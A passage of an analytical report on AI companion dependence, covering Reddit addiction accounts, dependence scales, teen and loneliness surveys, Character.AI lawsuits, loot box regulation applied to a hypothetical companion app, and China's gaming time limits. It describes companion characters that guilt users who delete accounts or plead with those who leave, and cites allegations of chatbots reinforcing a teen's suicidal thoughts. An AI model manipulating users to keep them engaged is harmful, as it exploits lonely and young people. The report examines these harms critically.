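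In 79 entries, people reported whether an attempt to recover had worked. The most common approach was to cut down or quit, which 13 people found helpful and 15 did not. Substitutes such as writing, drawing or a new hobby helped role-players in 18 of 19 cases. Spending more time with other people helped all four companion users who mentioned it and none of the three role-players. If the type of addiction made no difference, this split would occur about once in 35 times. But the researchers compared several strategies, which makes a chance split more likely, and people may be more likely to post about a recovery that worked. These results are therefore more useful as ideas for a trial than as advice.

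Accounts like these can show how a design might keep someone using a companion, and outsiders can check some of the details. One user objected to a Character.AI message warning people who were deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". Anyone who started to delete an account could have confirmed that the message appeared.

The accounts can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers searched for words such as "addiction" and took only the top results in each forum. The sample might look much the same whether one in ten of Character.AI's 12 million monthly users were addicted or one in 10,000. Even the lower rate would mean 1,200 people, more than enough to write all 334 entries.

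### When missing someone counts as a symptom

Shen and colleagues found at least one symptom in 197 entries. They took most of their categories from a standard model of behavioural addiction, which overlaps heavily with the criteria for gaming disorder. One test of whether these categories suit a relationship is to imagine the user saying the same thing about a friend.

| Symptom | Entries, out of 197 | If said about a friend |
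|---|---|---|
| Salience: it dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour | 109 (55%) | Normal early in a romance |
| Conflict: it interferes with work, school or other tasks | 63 (32%) | A problem if it lasts |
| Relapse: the person tries to cut down and can't | 45 (23%) | A problem |
| Withdrawal: the person feels bad without it | 38 (19%) | Missing someone |
| Mood modification: the person uses it to feel better | 28 (14%) | Ordinary comfort |

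The most common symptom is therefore one of the least informative. Conflict and relapse are much better evidence of compulsive use, and one person who reported both kept deleting and reinstalling the app. But the percentages are hard to interpret because nobody asked these users a fixed list of questions. Someone who didn't mention trying to quit may still have tried.

Role-play is already a kind of game, so the gaming criteria should fit it better than companionship, and the accounts roughly match this expectation. Among entries with symptoms, 36% of those about companionship described trouble managing emotions, compared with 17% of those about role-play. Part of that gap may come from the coding, because a post about crying over a chatbot is more likely to be coded as companionship. Tolerance, which usually means needing more of something for the same effect, fitted neither type well. Users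 described needing more hours less often than they described opening more chats or using chatbots for more purposes.

Missing an AI companion may be normal, but it gives the operator unusual power over the user, because the operator can charge for continued contact in a way that a friend normally wouldn't.

### Questionnaires about chatbot use

Most scales of problematic chatbot use are based partly on older ones. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) lists several, including the 11-item Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which follows the DSM-5 criteria for addiction, and a six-item scale adapted from one for social media. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025) started from the criteria for gaming disorder but added questions based on interviews to cover how people rely on a chatbot as they would on a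 person.

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, object to the whole approach, arguing that a behaviour counts as addictive only if there is convincing evidence of impaired control, distress and damage to everyday life, and that chatbot research had not provided it. Some people in the Reddit accounts do report such damage, which answers part of the objection. Their reports don't justify calling everyone who scores highly on a questionnaire addicted.

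Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, gave a modified version of the ChatGPT scale to 114 US adults a year after asking why they used AI. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Seven people (6%) scored above the midpoint, and nobody reached 4. People who had been more motivated to use AI, whether for company, escape, fun or practical help, scored higher a year later. Problematic use correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings and difficulties (0.69) than with how often people used it (0.44).

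Suh and colleagues conclude that what people use AI for matters more than how much they use it. That may be true, but the questionnaires would tend to produce this result anyway. The original scale treats turning to a chatbot to relieve anxiety or helplessness as a symptom, so it partly measures emotional use. The researchers also dropped the item about failed attempts to cut down, because another questionnaire in the survey covered it, and added one about becoming "fully absorbed". A contented user who gets absorbed and likes to talk when anxious would score higher on this version, but trying and failing to quit would add no points.

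There is less evidence from clinicians. Suh and colleagues cite a survey in which more than a third of psychologists said patients were using AI as an additional source of mental health care, which measures use rather than harm. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) warns that dependence on chatbots may be a "slippery slope toward species suicide". Its "clearest possible warning" is ChatGPT's answer when asked how it would take over the world, which is not evidence about patients.

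### Teenagers

Estimates of how many teenagers use chatbots socially depend heavily on the question asked. Robb reports that in the 2025 survey where 72% had tried a companion, 33% used companions for social interaction or relationships. That figure combines several uses, including role-play and conversation practice. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 about chatbots in general. Of these, 16% had ever used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

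Neither survey measured dependence. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17, comes closer. Among those who used AI, 20% said it would be somewhat or very hard to go without it for a month, as did 42% of daily users. But the survey counted search summaries and homework tools as AI, and 85% of users had used it for schoolwork, so these figures don't separate dependence on a companion from reliance on AI for schoolwork.

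About 37% of the young AI users had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI. A quarter of those, or about 9% of AI users in this age group, sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. Such feelings are fairly common, though a teenager can have them without neglecting anyone.

### Do lonely people seek companions?

In the same survey, 54% of daily AI users said they were lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media accepts that this gap could exist even if AI made nobody lonelier, because lonely people may turn to it for company.

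Surveys that follow the same people over time offer some support for both explanations, that lonely people seek out chatbots and that chatbots make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in four countries over a year. At least one of the four surveys was answered by 2,149 people, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and those who increased their use tended to feel more isolated afterwards. But the surveys measured isolation with a single question. With a broader measure of social connection, the researchers found that less connected people turned to chatbots, but not that chatbots left them less connected. The first explanation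 therefore has somewhat better support.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start had no clear direct link with well-being at the end. But people who used chatbots more intensively at the end spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

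This link through in-person contact was very small. Users one standard deviation above average for intensity had about 0.17 standard deviations less in-person contact, and each standard deviation of contact was associated with about 0.15 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of about 0.025 standard deviations. The researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether users saw friends less because of the chatbot or turned to it after they were already seeing friends less. Heavy users were less likely to return for that survey, which makes the results even less certain.

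The evidence on attachment anxiety, or worrying about whether other people care about you, is weaker. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* measures it with statements such as "I often worry that other people do not really love me." People with more attachment anxiety tend to report more problematic use, but the review *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* concludes that existing studies don't show whether the anxiety or the problematic use came first.

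Many users say companions help them. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, another review, finds that people value companions for venting, practising conversation, coping with stress and feeling less isolated. In Zhang and colleagues' first survey, 59% of participants were in a romantic relationship, so the stereotype of the solitary user is misleading.

Findings differ on whether the loneliest people benefit from AI companions. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which the positive link between companion use and well-being was strongest among very lonely people. But Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among users with few social contacts who sought emotional support from companions. The findings may differ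 partly because the studies compare different groups. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that users can be less lonely than non-users on average even if the most dependent users are the loneliest.

If lonely people seek out AI companions, the apps did not cause that loneliness, but many of the users who say goodbye and get a pleading reply will be lonely.

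### What the courts have decided

The best-known lawsuit over a companion app began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), Garcia alleged that the chatbots fostered an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship with him and reinforced his suicidal thoughts.

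In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She accepted that the app could be a product under product liability law, as long as the claims concerned defects in the app and not the ideas its characters expressed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death.

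No jury considered those questions, because Garcia agreed in January 2026 to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. ABC17 News reports that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing, so the settlements are not evidence for either side.

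Kentucky sued the company and its founders the day after the settlement became public. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), the state brought five counts and is seeking $2,000 per wilful violation. It alleges that the app encourages suicide, isolation and "psychological manipulation", that some characters imitate those in children's programmes, and that others posed as therapists. Most of these allegations concern content and marketing more than game techniques. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on any of them.

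The bankruptcy makes a ruling on the design less likely. A Chapter 11 filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against a company, although states can usually still enforce consumer law. In October, a coalition of states filed a notice, not a lawsuit, reserving their right to object to a sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states are concerned that a buyer could reverse Character.AI's limits on minors because they are voluntary.

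No court appears to have found, after hearing the evidence, that a companion app's design was defective because it was addictive. The nearest result is a social media case in which a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child. The judge let the verdict stand (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta settled the next case before its November trial (CBS News, *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial*, 2026), and Snap also settled, during jury selection (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). The verdict suggests that a jury could accept a similar claim about a companion app, but a plaintiff would have to prove it with evidence about that app.

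Lawsuits are even less reliable than Reddit posts for estimating how common dependence is, because families rarely sue unless something terrible has happened. However, lawsuits can reveal more about mechanisms, since a court can order a company to hand over chat logs, internal messages and A/B test results. A trial would probably have made some of that material public.

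## Loot box rules and studies of compliance

Courts have hardly begun to consider how AI companions are designed, but governments have regulated loot boxes for years. Some rules apply only if players can turn a prize into money. Others apply when a player pays for a random result, often only if the player is under 18.

A hypothetical companion app illustrates how much depends on these tests. It sells 1,000 coins for €10 and charges 200 coins (€2) for a random card. One draw in a hundred produces a rare picture of the user's character. Users can't trade or sell cards. Everyone gets one free draw each morning. The character is also unusually affectionate at unpredictable times. Most users are adults, but some are teenagers.

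### Gambling law and the value of a prize

Gambling laws generally require a stake, an element of chance and a prize, and countries disagree most about what counts as a prize. In Denmark, the prize must have monetary value, according to DLA Piper's *Navigating the regulatory maze* (2023), a guide to loot box law by country. The Danish regulator decided that loot boxes in *Star Wars Battlefront 2* weren't gambling, because players couldn't convert the contents into money. It took the opposite view of *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, because players could sell their items on other websites. France prohibits lotteries only where players can expect a financial gain. In the UK, a company needs a gambling licence if players can cash out what they win (Spritzer, Fortim and colleagues, *Banning loot boxes for minors*, 2026).

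The companion's cards have no resale value, so its draws probably fall outside all three laws. That could change if users started selling accounts that held rare cards, because a regulator would then have to decide whether those sales gave the cards a monetary value.

Belgium's test has no such requirement. Belgian law treats something as a game of chance if it involves a game, a wager, the possibility of winning or losing, and chance. In 2018 the Belgian Gaming Commission examined four video games and found that three broke the law. It told their operators to remove paid loot boxes or risk up to five years in prison and fines of up to €800,000, with the penalties doubled if the victims were minors.

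The companion's paid draw would probably meet the Belgian test, because the €2 would count as a wager and a common card as a loss. The company could answer that nobody loses, because every user gets a card. The Czech authorities take roughly this view and treat a loot box as a purchase of digital content, even if the content is random. The Belgian commission also objected to free loot boxes that direct players to paid ones, so it might object to the free morning draw too.

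The Dutch gambling regulator fined Electronic Arts €10 million over the card packs in its *FIFA* football games, but in March 2022 the country's highest administrative court overturned the fine. The court reasoned that players mostly obtained and opened the packs as part of a football game that depended on skill, so the packs weren't a separate game of chance. A companion company would find this argument harder to use, because its users would draw cards as part of a conversation, which isn't a game of skill.

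In the US, the main dispute is about Valve, the company behind *Counter-Strike 2*, *Team Fortress 2* and *Dota 2*. New York's attorney general sued it in February 2026 for promoting illegal gambling. *New York sues Valve over loot boxes* (2026) reports that the complaint compares the spinning wheel that reveals each item to a slot machine and points out that players can sell what they win. Valve has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Esports Radar, and the court doesn't appear to have ruled yet. Sports Litigation Alert's *Valve Responds to the New York Attorney General Lawsuit* (2026) reports Valve's defence that mystery boxes have long existed, both as physical goods and online, and that players should be free to transfer their items.

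Earlier American cases favored the industry. Trellis' *New York Attorney General Sues Valve Over Loot Box Gambling Allegations* describes two, *Mai v. Supercell* and *Taylor v. Apple*, in which the judges relied on the fact that players couldn't cash out their prizes. Valve can't easily make the same argument about its own items. But it won a case in Washington state in 2022, when a federal appeals court noted that the state's courts and lawmakers had not classified loot boxes as gambling. Frankfurt Kurnit's *New York and Washington Take on the Final Boss of Loot Boxes* explains that a new suit there, *Flauto v. Valve*, may force a court to decide whether loot boxes are gambling, but only if the players have standing under a Washington statute.

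For a companion app, what a draw awards could matter a great deal in these two states. Both states define a thing of value broadly enough to include extra service or entertainment without charge. In 2018 the same appeals court held, in *Kater v. Churchill Downs*, that virtual casino chips qualified under Washington law because players needed them to keep playing. Under that reasoning, a draw that produces only pictures is fairly safe, but one that sometimes produces coins or free messages is much closer to gambling.

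### Bans on sales to minors

Brazil's Law 15.211/2025 bans paid loot boxes in games that are aimed at minors or that minors are likely to use. Daniel, in *Brazil's Digital ECA*, dates its entry into force to March 2026 and notes that the law is based on how loot boxes affect young people's behaviour rather than on whether they are gambling.

Brazil defines a loot box as a random virtual item or advantage that a player pays for without knowing what it will be. The definition covers both decorative and useful items, whether or not they can be sold. Coins bought with real money count as payment, and a company that publishes the odds is still subject to the ban. Free random rewards are exempt. The penalties include fines of up to 10% of revenue and suspension of the service.

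The companion's €2 draw clearly fits this definition, while the free morning draw and the affection don't. The company would have to argue instead that its app isn't a game or that minors are unlikely to use it. The first argument would be hard to make for an app with levels, cards and a game centre. The second would be weak if a 15-year-old only had to tick a box to get in.

American regulators have reached a similar result for one company without relying on a loot box law. *Regulatory glare turns on video-games sector in global push to protect children* (Brandstätter, 2025) mentions the Federal Trade Commission's action against Cognosphere, which makes the gacha game *Genshin Impact*. Under a settlement announced in January 2025, the company agreed to pay $20 million and to stop selling loot boxes to under-16s without a parent's consent. The case relied on consumer protection and children's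 privacy law, so the Commission did not have to prove that the prizes were worth money.

### Age ratings

Age ratings don't depend on whether loot boxes are gambling either. Australia rates games with paid loot boxes "Mature", meaning it doesn't recommend them for children under 15. PEGI, the rating system used in the UK and much of Europe, used to only label games that sell random items. Since June 2026 it has rated new games that sell them at least 16, as Osborne Clarke's *Games with loot boxes get 16-plus age rating in Europe* (2026) explains. The US ratings board has refused to do the same, so the same game can carry a much lower rating there.

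PEGI's other new criteria are more relevant to companions because some of them apply to free features. A game that rewards players for coming back, for example with daily gifts or login streaks, is rated at least 7. One that punishes them for staying away by removing content or progress is rated at least 12. The invented companion's free morning draw would count towards its rating, and a relationship level that fell after a missed day would raise the minimum to 12. It is harder to say whether a character that only sulks after an absence is punishing the user, and Osborne Clarke considers the line between reward and punishment unclear even for ordinary games.

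Germany's ratings board introduced similar criteria in 2023. Its managing director, quoted by Bird & Bird, said that at least one criterion had applied to about 30% of the games submitted since, and that about a third of those games had received a higher rating as a result. By those figures, the criteria raised the ratings of roughly one in ten games submitted.

However, the new PEGI criteria don't cover games submitted before June 2026, and publishers don't have to resubmit an old game even after a substantial update. A companion app rated in 2025 could therefore add card draws without these criteria affecting its rating. It's also uncertain how strictly PEGI would apply criteria written for games to an app presented as a friend.

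### Publishing the odds

China requires companies to publish the contents of a random draw and the probability of each result. The rules DLA Piper describes come from a 2016 notice, which the government has abolished but regulators still follow. Companies must also publish the results of players' draws and keep the records for at least 90 days. They can't let players exchange items or virtual currency for money, and they can't charge players money or virtual currency directly for a draw. Taken literally, this last rule would ban the companion's draw, but loot boxes remain common in Chinese games.

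South Korea has legally required game companies to publish loot box odds since March 2024. Two months before the requirement took effect, its competition authority fined the game company Nexon 11.6 billion won, almost $9 million, partly for lowering the odds of valuable results in *MapleStory* without telling players. Japan leaves the odds mainly to industry guidelines, but since 2012 its consumer agency has treated "complete gacha", in which players who collect a full set of random items win a further prize, as illegal. The last item can take very many draws to get, because most draws by then produce duplicates. A companion app that unlocked a new scene for users who had collected all ten of a character's outfits through random draws would risk breaking the Japanese rule, even if each draw were legal.

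The British government decided in 2022 not to extend gambling law to loot boxes and asked the industry to regulate itself. A year later the industry published 11 principles, which include disclosing loot boxes before people buy or download a game, giving clear odds, and preventing under-18s from buying loot boxes without a parent's consent. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority has also ruled that app store listings must disclose loot boxes, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

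The invented companion could satisfy most of these rules without changing the draw itself, by showing "1%" beside the draw button and mentioning random purchases in its store listing.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The EU may soon go much further. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the member states can still amend the proposal before it becomes law. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

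The proposal covers "paid-for variable reward systems". Petrov (2026) reports in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* that adults could still buy the draws, but companies would have to show what a draw can contain and the odds of each type of item, and let users switch the draws off. Evans (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act would tighten rules on loot boxes*, adds that the draft includes spending limits. Companies would also have to show prices in virtual currency alongside a real-money equivalent that ignores bulk discounts. For example, an AI companion would have to show "€2" next to "200 coins", even to a user who had bought the coins more cheaply in a large bundle.

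Companies couldn't sell random rewards to minors at all, and paid virtual currency would be off for minors until a parent turned it on. These rules would apply if a product is directed at minors or the company knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. The company wouldn't have to collect extra personal data to find out a user's age.

Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026) describes a leaked draft under which a game has a significant audience of minors if at least a quarter of its players are under 18. Minors hold roughly a tenth of Character.AI's US accounts, so it might fall well below that threshold. The company would still have to protect any user it knew to be a minor.

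The ban could be broader than it looks, because the proposal treats age ratings as evidence of whom a product is for. Two trade bodies, Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation, say that this would treat every game rated below 18 as directed at children. Petrov points out that selling loot boxes gives a new game a PEGI rating of 16, which on the trade bodies' reading would bring it under the ban. A publisher would need a rating of 18 to keep selling them. This would hurt a football game more than a companion app whose maker already describes it as for adults.

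The trade bodies call the proposal "game over for the European games industry", according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026). Germany's games association objects that the proposal sets the same bans for 6-year-olds and 17-year-olds. This objection is fair for currency controls but weaker for loot boxes, since surveys have linked loot box spending to problem gambling among 16- to 18-year-olds too. Some critics want stricter rules instead. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) quotes the complaint that the Commission "chose to bow to the tech bros".

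### Affection that costs nothing

Nearly all of these rules apply only when the user pays, so they don't cover a companion that is unpredictably affectionate without charging for it. The table shows how the rules would apply to the invented app.

| Rule | Paid card draw | Unpredictable free affection |
|---|---|---|
| Danish, French and UK gambling law | Probably not covered unless users can sell the cards | Not covered |
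| Belgian gambling law | Probably banned | Not covered, because there is no wager |
| Dutch gambling law since 2022 | Uncertain, because the app has no game of skill | Not covered |
| New York and Washington gambling law | Unsettled, and riskier if prizes include free service | Not covered without a stake |
| Brazil's ban | Banned if the app is a game that minors are likely to use | Exempt |
| PEGI | At least 16 for a newly rated game | No effect, unless it rewards return or punishes absence |
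| Odds rules in China and South Korea | The company must publish the odds | Not covered |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | Odds and an off switch for adults, banned for minors | Possibly covered by the general rules on manipulation and compulsive use |

The Digital Fairness Act is the main exception because two of its articles don't depend on a purchase. Article 17 would let adults turn off features designed to encourage compulsive use. Petrov gives engagement streaks and notifications that the user didn't trigger as examples, and the Commission could add others later. An "I missed you" notification would fit easily, but varying warmth within a conversation would not. It is also hard to imagine a switch for that variation. A company can turn off a streak without changing the rest of the app, but turning off variation in a character's replies would give users a different and probably duller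 character.

Article 10 of the proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would ban online interfaces that are likely to manipulate consumers or materially distort their economic behaviour. It would apply to any business with an online interface, so it would cover companion apps whether or not they count as games. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, so the ban could protect even users who never pay. A character that pleads with users who say goodbye could therefore break the rule, and a regulator could cite experiments in which such replies kept people in the conversation. The regulator would have much less evidence against a character that is warm at unpredictable times, because language models' replies vary anyway and no known trial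 has tested whether the timing of warmth keeps people talking.

Charging for each reply would blur the line between the table's two columns. Suppose a companion app charges 20 coins for each picture its character sends, and an AI model generates a new picture each time. The user pays for a virtual item without knowing exactly what it will be, which closely resembles a loot box as Brazil defines it. The same is true of paying for an image from any AI image generator. Regulators could distinguish loot boxes from generated images by asking whether the company chose a set of prizes and made some of them rare. Without that distinction, a duty to publish odds would make little sense, because a newly generated picture doesn't come from a list.

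### How far companies comply

Leon Xiao, a legal scholar, has produced many of the studies that check whether companies follow loot box rules. The best known, *Breaking ban* (2023), examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium in 2022, four years after the regulator declared paid loot boxes illegal. It found that 82 of them still made money from purchases with random rewards.

The Belgian figure is no lower than the UK's, although the UK had no ban. *What are the odds?* (Xiao, Henderson and Newall) found loot boxes in 77 of the UK's 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in mid-2021. The Belgian figure probably overstates the share among all games, because a game that stops selling loot boxes may earn less and drop off the highest-grossing list. Some large companies obeyed the ban, including Electronic Arts, which stopped selling the currency for its *FIFA* packs in Belgium in 2019.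 Spritzer and colleagues report that where companies removed loot boxes, Belgian teenagers still got to them through other accounts, VPNs (which disguise a user's location) and grey markets.

Most companies can comply with a rule to disclose loot box odds and still leave most buyers uninformed. *Gaming the system* (Xiao et al., 2021) found loot boxes in 91 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in China. Of those 91 games, 87 (96%) complied by publishing their odds, but only five displayed them automatically on the purchase screen. In the others, players had to look for the odds, for example behind a small button or on a website.

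The comparison between China and the UK suggests that games are more likely to disclose loot box odds when the law requires it than when only an app store does. Apple has required games in its App Store to disclose odds since 2017, but only 64% of the UK games with loot boxes did so in 2021. The two countries also differ in how closely officials watch game companies, so the difference in law may not explain the whole gap.

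The UK industry's 11 principles don't seem to have solved the problem. In a 2025 study, *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation on the Apple App Store*, Xiao and Lund found widespread breaches among top iPhone games. Advertising rules are also often broken. Spritzer and colleagues cite another 2025 study, by Xiao, Deery and others, that used Meta's public ad archive and found many ads in the UK and South Korea that failed to disclose loot boxes.

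Companion apps could easily comply less often than the top-grossing games in these samples, which regulators and app stores have good reason to notice. Spritzer and colleagues expect large companies in Brazil to comply more readily than the many small developers of mobile games, and small studios also make many companion apps.

These studies mostly check whether a company publishes odds, which is easier than checking whether the odds are true. The invented companion promises a rare card 1% of the time, so a tester who makes 1,000 draws should expect about ten. Getting only three would be good evidence of false odds, because true odds would produce so few in only about one in a hundred such tests. But the test would cost €2,000. A regulator with access to the company's records could check millions of draws for almost nothing, and China makes such a check possible by requiring companies to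 keep records.

### Compliance and harm

Full compliance with a loot box rule wouldn't prove that the rule helps anyone, because companies rarely give up the income when a government restricts loot boxes. Spritzer and colleagues say that companies in Belgium, the Netherlands and China often replaced loot boxes with fixed-reward purchases, such as battle passes, which unlock a known series of items as the player progresses.

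Suppose Brazilian teenagers spent an average of R$40 a month on loot boxes and R$10 on battle passes before the ban, and R$5 and R$35 after it. A compliance study would report success because spending on loot boxes fell by almost 90%, but total spending fell by only 20%. If the ban was meant to stop paid chance from leading some teenagers towards gambling, the change could benefit them even though they spend nearly as much as before. It has achieved much less if the aim was to prevent overspending.

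Brazil's ban, which Spritzer and colleagues call a natural experiment, has been in force for less than a year, and any effect on gambling problems would take longer to appear. Simply comparing Brazilian teenagers before and after March 2026 could also mislead, because the same law restricts personalised advertising to minors. Researchers would learn more by following teenagers in Brazil and in a similar country without a ban, and by collecting payment records for all in-game purchases. They should analyse the heaviest spenders separately. When *Heroes of the Storm* removed loot boxes, problem gamblers seemed to spend less in the game, a change that an average across all players could hide.

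Odds disclosure needs a different test, because it leaves the product on sale and relies on buyers to act on the information. A company could show the odds prominently to a random half of its adult users, keep them behind a button for the rest, and compare the two groups' spending over several months. The heaviest spenders probably already know the odds after hundreds of draws, so disclosure may mostly affect people who would never have spent much.

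## Tests of warnings, breaks and time limits

A company can comply fully with a rule without changing how its users behave. Some of the best attempts to measure behaviour concern China's limits on how long children may play online games. Companion apps could adopt similar limits, or add warnings, breaks and reminders that the character is an AI, but most of the evidence on such measures comes from other products.

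### China's 2019 limits

In November 2019, China barred online game companies from letting under-18s play between 10 pm and 8 am, or for more than an hour and a half a day (three hours on public holidays). *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) compared the 11 weeks before the rule with the 11 weeks after it, using records of 7 billion hours of play from Unity, whose software many studios use to build games. It counted a player's week as heavy if they played for more than four hours a day on six days.

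The share of player profiles with a heavy week rose from 0.77% before the rule to 0.88% after it, and average play rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. Heavy play rose more in Belgium, Poland and Sweden over the same weeks, so the Chinese rule probably didn't cause the rise. There was also no reduction among 10,000 people who had played in all 22 weeks.

These records are weaker evidence against the rule than they seem, because they don't include anyone's age. The games company Tencent reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time on its games in China in September 2020. If 6.4% of the profiles in the Unity data belonged to minors, and minors were as likely as adults to play heavily, a rule that stopped all of them from playing heavily would have lowered the overall share only from 0.77% to 0.72%. That is a smaller change than the rise that occurred. The researchers had also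 decided in advance to treat a change as meaningful only if the odds of heavy play changed by a factor of two. The rule couldn't have halved those odds unless minors made up about half of all heavy players.

Zendle and colleagues accept that children could have played less while adults played more, but they think the most plausible explanation is that the rule didn't work. Their data don't clearly show which explanation is right. The records also come mainly from small studios, so they may include children who were shut out of Tencent's games and moved to games that didn't check their age.

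### The stricter 2021 limits

In 2021, China restricted minors' online gaming to 8 pm to 9 pm on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Zendle and colleagues' records again show no fall in play, with the same uncertainty about players' ages. Wang (2026), in *Restricting Video Games in China*, avoided this problem by comparing minors with people just too old for the rule to apply.

The method, called difference-in-differences, uses the older group to estimate what would have happened without the rule. Suppose the share of 17-year-olds who play games falls from 60% to 45%, while the share of 18-year-olds falls from 60% to 55%. The rule doesn't apply to the 18-year-olds, so something else presumably caused their 5-point fall. The estimated effect of the rule is the other 10 points of the 17-year-olds' 15-point fall.

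Wang studied the time limits' effects on high school students aged 16 to 19, using a national survey conducted in 2020 and 2022. The limits lowered the share of minors who played games by 10 or 11 percentage points, from 58% before the policy. They also reduced minors' total internet use by about 56 minutes a day, or roughly a fifth. But Wang found no measurable improvement in study time, grades or physical health, and some signs of lower mental well-being. Mock exam results from 19,203 students in the city of Binzhou showed no reliable benefit either.

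The survey relied on students' own reports, and only the minors had a reason to hide illegal play, so comparing them with adults can't remove that bias. Most of the 18- and 19-year-olds were probably in their final year of school, with a college entrance exam approaching, so their habits might have changed differently from the minors' anyway. Among all 16- to 19-year-olds, including those who had left school, the effect on whether people played at all was small and not statistically significant.

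Wang's study is still the best evidence that the limits reduced play, because it compares people the rule covered with similar people it didn't cover. It also shows that teenagers who gain a free hour a day don't necessarily spend it on something better, so a teenager who loses access to a companion may not spend that time with friends.

### Ways around the limits

*Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 430 young people three months after the 2021 limits began. All had previously played for at least two hours a day. Fourteen per cent admitted using a relative's identity to keep playing, and 3% had rented an account. Wang cites other reports that about a third of minors used their parents' accounts.

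When they couldn't play, 59% of the heavy gamers watched short videos, 36% played sports and 23% played games that the limits didn't cover. Participants could choose several answers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policy increased short video use, but they surveyed participants only once and didn't ask how much video participants had watched before. The drop in internet use that Wang found suggests videos didn't replace all of the lost gaming.

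Xiao (2025), in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, pointed out the more basic problem that everyone in the survey had been playing for at least two hours a day, even though the 2019 rule already limited them to 90 minutes on ordinary days. Young people who were exceeding one limit before the next was introduced may not be representative of others.

Zhou, Liao and colleagues replied in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (2025) with a broader sample of 2,715 young people, whose average age was about 11. They reported 93.6% compliance and a fall in play from 60 to 44 minutes a day. These two results are hard to reconcile, because 44 minutes a day is about five hours a week and the rule allows only three in a week without holidays. They note that the total may include offline games, which the rule doesn't cover. If it includes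 few of them, compliance must have been lower than 93.6%.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, followed 459 rural adolescents for a year from September 2021. Among the 151 whose questionnaire scores put them in an "addiction group", play fell from 3.5 to 2.6 hours a week, and the average addiction score fell below the cut-off. Yang and colleagues credit the policy, but the study had no comparison group outside the rule, and its first survey began just as the stricter limits took effect. Some people score high because they are having a bad month, and they tend to score lower the next time with or without a policy change. Nearly half of the addiction group didn't own a smartphone, so many were presumably playing on someone else's.

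Official claims went much further. The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022) quotes a government-run industry body saying that minors' gaming addiction had been "basically resolved", partly because more than 75% of young players played for less than three hours a week. Wang puts the previous year's figure at 68%, so most young players were already below that level. Hours of play also aren't among the criteria for gaming disorder.

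South Korea's narrower "Cinderella law" barred online game companies from serving under-16s between midnight and 6 am from 2011 to 2021. Zendle and colleagues cite a survey analysis in which the restrictions didn't seem to reduce playing time, while Yang and colleagues mention a report that internet use fell only in the first two years. Total hours are a poor test of this law, because a child who played from 9 pm to 11 pm instead of from midnight to 2 am would play just as much but might sleep better.

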